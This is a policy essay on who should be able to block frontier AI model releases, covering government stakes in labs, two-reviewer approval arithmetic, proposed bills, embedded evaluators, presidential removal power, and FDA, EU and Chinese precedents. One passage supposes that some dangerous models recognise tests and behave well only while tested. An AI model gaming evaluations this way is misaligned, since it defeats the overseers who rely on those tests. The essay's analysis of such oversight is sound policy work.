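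Officials held early talks in June about labs voluntarily giving the government shares, according to Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*. Trump said he liked the idea of "a partnership with the American public". Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted a national investment fund to hold the shares, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the money into savings accounts for children. In July, Altman suggested that each leading lab give the government a 5% stake, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, points out that giving up a stake could improve OpenAI's relations with the administration and reduce public hostility to the industry.

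A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would require the largest AI companies to hand over half their stock to a public fund, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

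Sanders also promises everyone about $1,000 a year. That would take roughly $350 billion a year, and the fund could not sell its stock to raise it. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the money would come from dividends, though Sanders admits that many AI companies aren't profitable. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay about $700 billion a year in dividends. The bill had no official cosponsors when he introduced it.

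The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much control it brings:

| Stake | Size | Say over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, a chipmaker (2025) | About 10% | Very little, because the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters |
| U.S. Steel (2025) | One "golden share" | A veto over some company decisions |
| Altman's suggestion (2026) | 5% of each leading lab | No board seats |
| Sanders's bill (2026) | 50% of the largest AI companies | Voting shares that could block decisions |

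A golden share in a lab could give the executive a final say over releases even if the government owned little of the company. U.S. Steel's charter gives the golden share's veto to Trump, or a person he names, while he is president. A similar share in OpenAI could let one person block a model, with no law specifying the permitted reasons.

Officials can sometimes influence a company without owning any of it. In November the board of the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, less than two weeks after dismissing him over alleged misconduct. According to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026), the White House had reportedly lobbied hard for his return. Trump also personally holds Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars. A White House spokesman quoted by CBS News denied any conflict of interest and said outside institutions manage the investments.

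Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a government with shares is like a referee with a stake in the teams. If the government owned part of OpenAI but not Anthropic, it would gain by approving OpenAI's models sooner. Altman's idea of equal stakes would reduce that problem among the leading labs, but the government would still profit from quick releases and from rules that kept new competitors out.

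### Who would be left to say no?

A takeover would largely remove the developer as a check on the executive. Because Anthropic owned its models, it could refuse to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance. It could also sue, and its lawsuit made Emil Michael's memo public. A government laboratory would have no comparable right to refuse the president or take him to court over how he used its model. Its staff could resign or complain to Congress, but they might go to prison for telling the public about classified work.

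Hiring private contractors would preserve only part of this check. The government owned the Hanford plant, so when DuPont withdrew in 1946, General Electric took over and the work continued. A lab that left a national AI project might likewise have to leave the weights behind.

A government takeover could also make it harder for the public to learn about mistakes. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first disclosed the July break-in. If OpenAI's agents had belonged to a secret government project, officials might have asked Hugging Face to keep quiet without having to worry about a competitor's investigation.

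Aschenbrenner replies that the US military could already seize power, and nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies nuclear weapons. This is a fair objection to relying on company executives to protect democracy. But his argument assumes that soldiers would refuse illegal orders, and the paper on AI-enabled coups warns that AI might replace those soldiers.

Forethought suggests a compromise in which the central project does only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then shares models close to its best with several private companies. People outside government would then have capable systems and the expertise to question official claims. But the companies would depend on the project for their next model, so they would need protection from officials who might cut them off for criticism.

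## Which checks would make a final decision more trustworthy?

If the state built and judged its own models, it alone would decide whether they were safe, just as an unsupervised lab does. The obvious remedy is to require someone else's approval before a release. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the benefits and drawbacks of such a requirement.

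### One approval or two

Sah and Stiglitz compared organisations that have to accept or reject projects without knowing which ones are good. In a hierarchy, as they defined it, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In a polyarchy one approval is enough, because a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another. Their arithmetic was meant for business investments but also works for AI models.

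Suppose a reviewer approves a safe model with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often a lab or an agency gets this wrong. Now suppose two such reviewers judge independently. If both must approve, a dangerous model gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and a safe one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If one approval is enough, a model is blocked only when both reject it, so a dangerous model gets through with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, and a safe one with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

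The table applies these figures to 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous.

| Rule | Chance that a safe model passes | Chance that a dangerous model passes | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.90 | 0.20 | 9 | 2 |
| Both must approve | 0.81 | 0.04 | 17.1 | 0.4 |
| Either is enough | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

Compared with a single reviewer, requiring both approvals stops 1.6 more dangerous models and blocks 8.1 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is more than about five times as bad as blocking a safe one. Releasing a model that could help cause a catastrophe is easily that much worse, especially since blocking often means only a delay, such as the 13 days that GPT-5.6 spent in restricted preview. But if only one model in 100 is dangerous, releasing a dangerous model has to be about 56 times as bad. Requiring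 both approvals therefore makes more sense for the few most capable models than for every chatbot.

If the government can veto a release, a model comes out only when both the government and the lab agree to it. If officials can instead force a reluctant lab to supply a model, either side can put it into use alone, and the lab's caution no longer protects anyone.

Appeals can also weaken the check. Suppose a lab could appeal every refusal to a court that reassessed the model's safety from scratch and could approve the model on its own. With the same error rates, a dangerous model would be approved 36% of the time, more often than if the agency decided alone. This is a good reason for judges to review whether officials followed the law and had evidence, and to leave the technical judgment to people who test models.

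### When the reviewers share their evidence

The figure of 0.04 is correct only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. In practice, the agency may rely heavily on the lab's own safety report. If it follows the lab's judgement half the time and judges independently otherwise, a dangerous model gets through with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12, three times as often as before. If the agency always follows the lab, the probability is 0.2, the same as with one approval, so the second approval only adds delay.

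The agency would still make some mistakes even if it ran its own tests. Suppose 15% of dangerous models can recognise any test and behave well in it. A reviewer who passes 20% of all dangerous models must then miss about 6% of the rest. Two reviewers together would catch almost all of the rest, but both would still pass the models that recognise every test, so just over 15% of dangerous models would get through. Another tester would help less than a different kind of evidence, such as records of what the model did during months of ordinary work inside the company.

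A lab might also check less carefully because it expects officials to catch its mistakes. If it began approving 40% of dangerous models instead of 20%, the share that both the lab and officials approve would double from 4% to 8%.

### What the labs propose

Anthropic asked for a government blocking power before officials used one against it. On 10 June 2026, two days before the order on Fable 5, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory tests. Turan's *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (2026) reports that he used the Federal Aviation Administration as his example of a regulator. He proposed limiting the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα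 υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports that he also wanted guarantees against political favouritism.

After losing two products, the company still supported a blocking power. Its reply to the order, which Marcus quotes in *What Washington must do*, called for that power to be used under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Commerce Department's handling of Fable 5 fell short on most of those points.

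Amodei's principles of 30 November reach further into the company. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies, or private testers they have approved, test and audit the models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk, the authorities can stop its release, training or internal use, under clear procedures.
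3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee.
4. Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can stop the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. It would give people time to study each model before that model helped make the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, much shorter than the one it wants the law to require.

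These principles would let officials act against models that labs haven't released, which the June order doesn't allow. They would also make the regulator very powerful. UA.News reports that Amodei wants the responsible agency to set the capability thresholds. The agency could then change a threshold to target one company, unless it had to publish the threshold in advance.

Officials could publish their thresholds without revealing how they test. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

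In June, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that officials who did not know what would make a model safe enough would always refuse permission. That prediction was wrong, since the public got GPT-5.6 within weeks. His complaint that nobody knew the requirements has held up better.

OpenAI's statement of 30 November, which came a few hours after Amodei's essay, proposes limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Before passing each capability threshold, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, starting with whether people can still monitor what the model is doing, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

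OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that labs already calculate it and that OpenAI has promised to publish its own figures over time. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that labs calculate it differently. Perplexity is also only loosely related to danger, because two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in hacking ability after further training.

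More importantly, OpenAI's November statement doesn't explain what the government would do or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, as UA.News points out. OpenAI's June paper at least gave CAISI an advisory role. The November statement proposes what to measure but names no decision-maker, so each lab could still decide for itself what the measurements meant.

Some politicians think both companies ask for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would leave officials less discretion, but somebody would still have to decide whether a particular model was too powerful to control.

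### What Congress could pass

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, relies on private reviewers working under government supervision. The most detailed description of the July text comes from an opinion newsletter that wants the bill changed, Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*:

- Large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and independent auditors check every year that they follow it.
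- Very large developers also hire a verification organisation, which judges whether the plan would be adequate even if the company followed it perfectly. This group includes only companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years.
- A new under secretary in the Commerce Department licenses the verifiers.
- The government can impose emergency restrictions when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Companies can ask for an administrative review and a limited court review, and can still bring constitutional claims.

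The verifier could catch a mistake that the lab and Commerce would both miss. But the lab hires the verifier and will want a lenient one. The power to revoke a verifier's licence should discourage leniency, though officials could also use it to threaten a verifier whose findings they disliked.

A verifier might also find a serious weakness when no catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for private verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make a company fix such weaknesses early. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly says in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools.

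Amuse on X worries more about safe models being held back. If only a few organisations qualify as verifiers and each review takes months, the shortage could keep a new lab out of the market as effectively as a ban. The bill partly addresses this by exempting smaller companies from verification and having Congress's audit office check every year whether there are enough verifiers.

By November Trahan was rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version adds audits of recursive self-improvement, expands incident reporting and overrides only weaker state laws. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the July version would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Keeping stricter state laws would preserve a check that the president doesn't control. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so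 the bill could lose its main Republican supporter.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed having the government test models instead. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose laboratories already handle nuclear secrets. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those who deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

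The bill requires developers to take part in its testing programme, but they could still release a model that did badly. The Energy Secretary would have to propose a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Officials might still delay a release by repeatedly asking for more information, since a developer that didn't supply it would be breaking the law.

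| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The government, in an emergency | Audits and reports from licensed verifiers | Administrative review and limited court review |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department, if the developer doesn't comply | Government tests, with access to code and weights | Ordinary court review |
| Amodei's principles | The authorities | Tests by agencies or approved private testers, and embedded evaluators | Clear procedures, which a law would have to define |
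| OpenAI's November statement | Not stated | Perplexity and other evaluations | Not stated |

Anthropic's draft bill is stricter than any of these about who decides, because only a judge could stop a model.

The Democrats who take over Congress in January want to act on AI, but they can't pass a law alone. They will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the number usually needed to end debate, and they will lack the two-thirds majority in each house needed to override a veto. Any bill that limits the president's discretion over AI therefore needs either his signature or many Republican votes.

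### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and Amodei says they have begun work at Anthropic. An evaluator can't veto anything, but can give officials evidence not selected by the company.

A tester who receives a finished model for 30 days sees how it behaves in tests, but an evaluator embedded in the lab could learn much more. An evaluator inside OpenAI in June might have seen the security alert about its agents and asked why the evaluation was still running. Embedded evaluators could also find out whether staff had asked for a delay and managers had refused.

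In practice, outside evaluators get less access than promised, which thezvi attributes to trade secrets and the expense and awkwardness of giving outsiders full access. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, since an evaluator might work at a competitor next year. Confidentiality rules and a ban on evaluators moving to competitors could reduce that risk. But if the company decides what to withhold, it can also withhold embarrassing information.

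A company can manipulate a written report more easily than it can mislead an evaluator who works inside it. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and keeps its own separate policy, and he fears that a less careful company would write whatever satisfied the regulator. An evaluator inside the company could compare the report with what people there do.

Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. But this kind of supervision can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. They had seen much of the trouble and had legal powers to act on it, whereas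 the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no such powers.

### Can Congress protect a regulator from the president?

An agency adds little to a president's judgement if he can dismiss its head for disagreeing with him. In terms of Sah and Stiglitz's model, the agency becomes a reviewer who copies the other reviewer. For most of a century, Congress dealt with this by creating commissions whose members the president could remove only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty.

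The Supreme Court ended for-cause removal protections for most agencies on 29 June 2026. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming cause. The Court ruled six to three that her legal protection was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that officials who use the president's power must answer to him, so that he can answer to the voters.

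Roberts left exceptions for offices that don't have executive power, such as the courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On the same day, the Court ruled that the administration had dismissed Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, without giving her a chance to argue her case. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow.

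An agency that ordered companies to withdraw AI models would look far more like the Federal Trade Commission than the central bank. Congress could still call it independent and give its members fixed terms, but the president could almost certainly dismiss them. Sanders's bill to take shares in AI companies includes a commission, and the president might be able to dismiss its members too if its votes counted as executive power.

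Congress could assign the testing of AI models to a different body from the one that can block them. In a passage quoted by Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". A testing body that reported to Congress and published its findings might fit that description. It could not block a model, because the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. But a president who approved a model after it failed a public test would have to explain the decision.

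The official in *Bowsher* was the head of Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). He serves a single 15-year term, long enough to outlast several presidents, but the president nominates him. In November 2026 a Senate committee scheduled a hearing for Trump's nominee, Eric Ueland of the White House budget office. Democratic members of the commission that recommends candidates said it had never met to consider any. Greenblatt (2026), in *Sinister Plot to Install ‘Project 2025’ Operative Is Busted*, an opinion piece that openly takes a side on the nominee, argues that the rush threatens the office's independence. The dispute matters for AI because the FRONTIER Act relies on the GAO to monitor the market for verifiers.

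Congress could also leave the final order to a judge, as Anthropic's draft bill does, since the president can't dismiss judges. Judges would need technical help and a short deadline. Private verifiers also have some protection from the president because they aren't his employees, though he would control the official who licenses them.

Finally, Congress can limit what an agency may do without limiting who runs it. A statute could list the only permitted reasons for blocking a model, set a deadline for the decision and require the agency to publish its explanation. The president could still dismiss the director, but the next director would have to obey the same law, and the dismissal would be a public sign that something was wrong.

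### What happened at the drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a useful test of that approach because it was never independent. It belongs to the health department, and the president can dismiss its commissioner at will. Officials above it have tried to block a product its scientists wanted to approve and to hurry another they wanted to study longer.

In 2011 the FDA considered letting shops sell Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive pill, to girls under 17 without a prescription. Its scientists concluded the pill was safe for them. On 7 December the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, ordered the agency to refuse. No health secretary had publicly overruled it on such a decision before. She said the manufacturer had not studied the youngest girls who could become pregnant, some of them only 11. The FDA commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, published a statement the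 same day saying she agreed with her scientists.

In April 2013 Judge Edward Korman ruled for campaigners who had sued. He called the secretary's decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified, and contrary to agency precedent" and ordered the FDA to lift the restrictions. The administration dropped its appeal in June, and the FDA approved the pill for all ages.

Korman could reverse the decision because the scientists' reasoning was on record and the law let him ask whether the secretary had acted arbitrarily. A lab that received an export letter would have neither advantage, since the government's tests may be secret and Congress exempted export controls from most of that review. The correction also took 18 months. A frontier model would be worth very little by then, so an AI appeal would have to take days or weeks to be useful.

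In 2020 Trump wanted a Covid-19 vaccine quickly, with an election on 3 November. FDA staff wanted manufacturers to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose, which made approval before the election very unlikely. In September Trump said the plan sounded like "a political move" and that the White House might not approve it.

The White House held up the document for about two weeks. On 6 October the FDA included the two-month standard in papers it published for a meeting of its outside advisers, and the White House then cleared the document. Nine manufacturers had already promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. The advisers discussed Pfizer's vaccine in public on 10 December and voted for it, and the FDA authorised it the next day. The Washington Post reported that the White House chief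 of staff had told the FDA commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise it that day or resign. Hahn disputed this. The advisers had already voted, so even if the report was right, the pressure changed the timing of the authorisation only by hours.

The standard survived because the FDA published it, outside experts were going to apply it in public, and the companies had their own reasons to wait. Waiting also did harm, because the vaccine worked and by December Covid-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day.

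The AI review of 2026 has little of this protection beyond the companies' own caution. Its framework is secret, and no panel of outside experts meets in public. Its default is also weaker. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so the drug stays off the market if a lazy or frightened official does nothing. An AI developer may release a model unless somebody stops it, so the same inaction would allow the release.

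### Europe and China

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. Developers have to notify the Commission of the most powerful ones, but they don't need permission to launch. The Commission can demand documents, require access to the source code, and test a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk to the European public, it can tell the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

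The Commission is also an executive body and promotes European AI, so it has some of the same conflicts of interest an American agency would have. But its powers come from a published law, a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model, and companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. No single national leader can dismiss the commissioner responsible. After four months, it is too early to say how well this works. The process is also slow by design. The Commission normally gathers evidence before it acts, and a harmful model might spread in the meantime.

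China requires approval before some generative AI services launch. Since August 2023, companies offering services that could influence public opinion have had to assess the services' security and register with the authorities. In practice, local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China review an application before the national office accepts it. The rules exempt models that a company only researches or uses internally, so a Chinese lab could run a dangerous model for months without registering it.

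Chinese regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. This suggests that an industry can grow even when its products need approval before launch, though many of those services were far from the frontier. The government also publishes the standard that companies use to assess themselves, which describes 31 types of risk and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A Chinese start-up therefore knows much more about its review than a small American lab does about the White House framework.

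But much of the Chinese test concerns the content of a model's answers. The rules require services to uphold "core socialist values", and under the standard, companies check that their models refuse forbidden questions. The Cyberspace Administration is also an office of the Communist Party, which leads the courts, so a company that lost its registration over a political answer would have little chance of winning an appeal. Publishing the criteria in advance doesn't protect anyone if the criteria serve the government's own interests.
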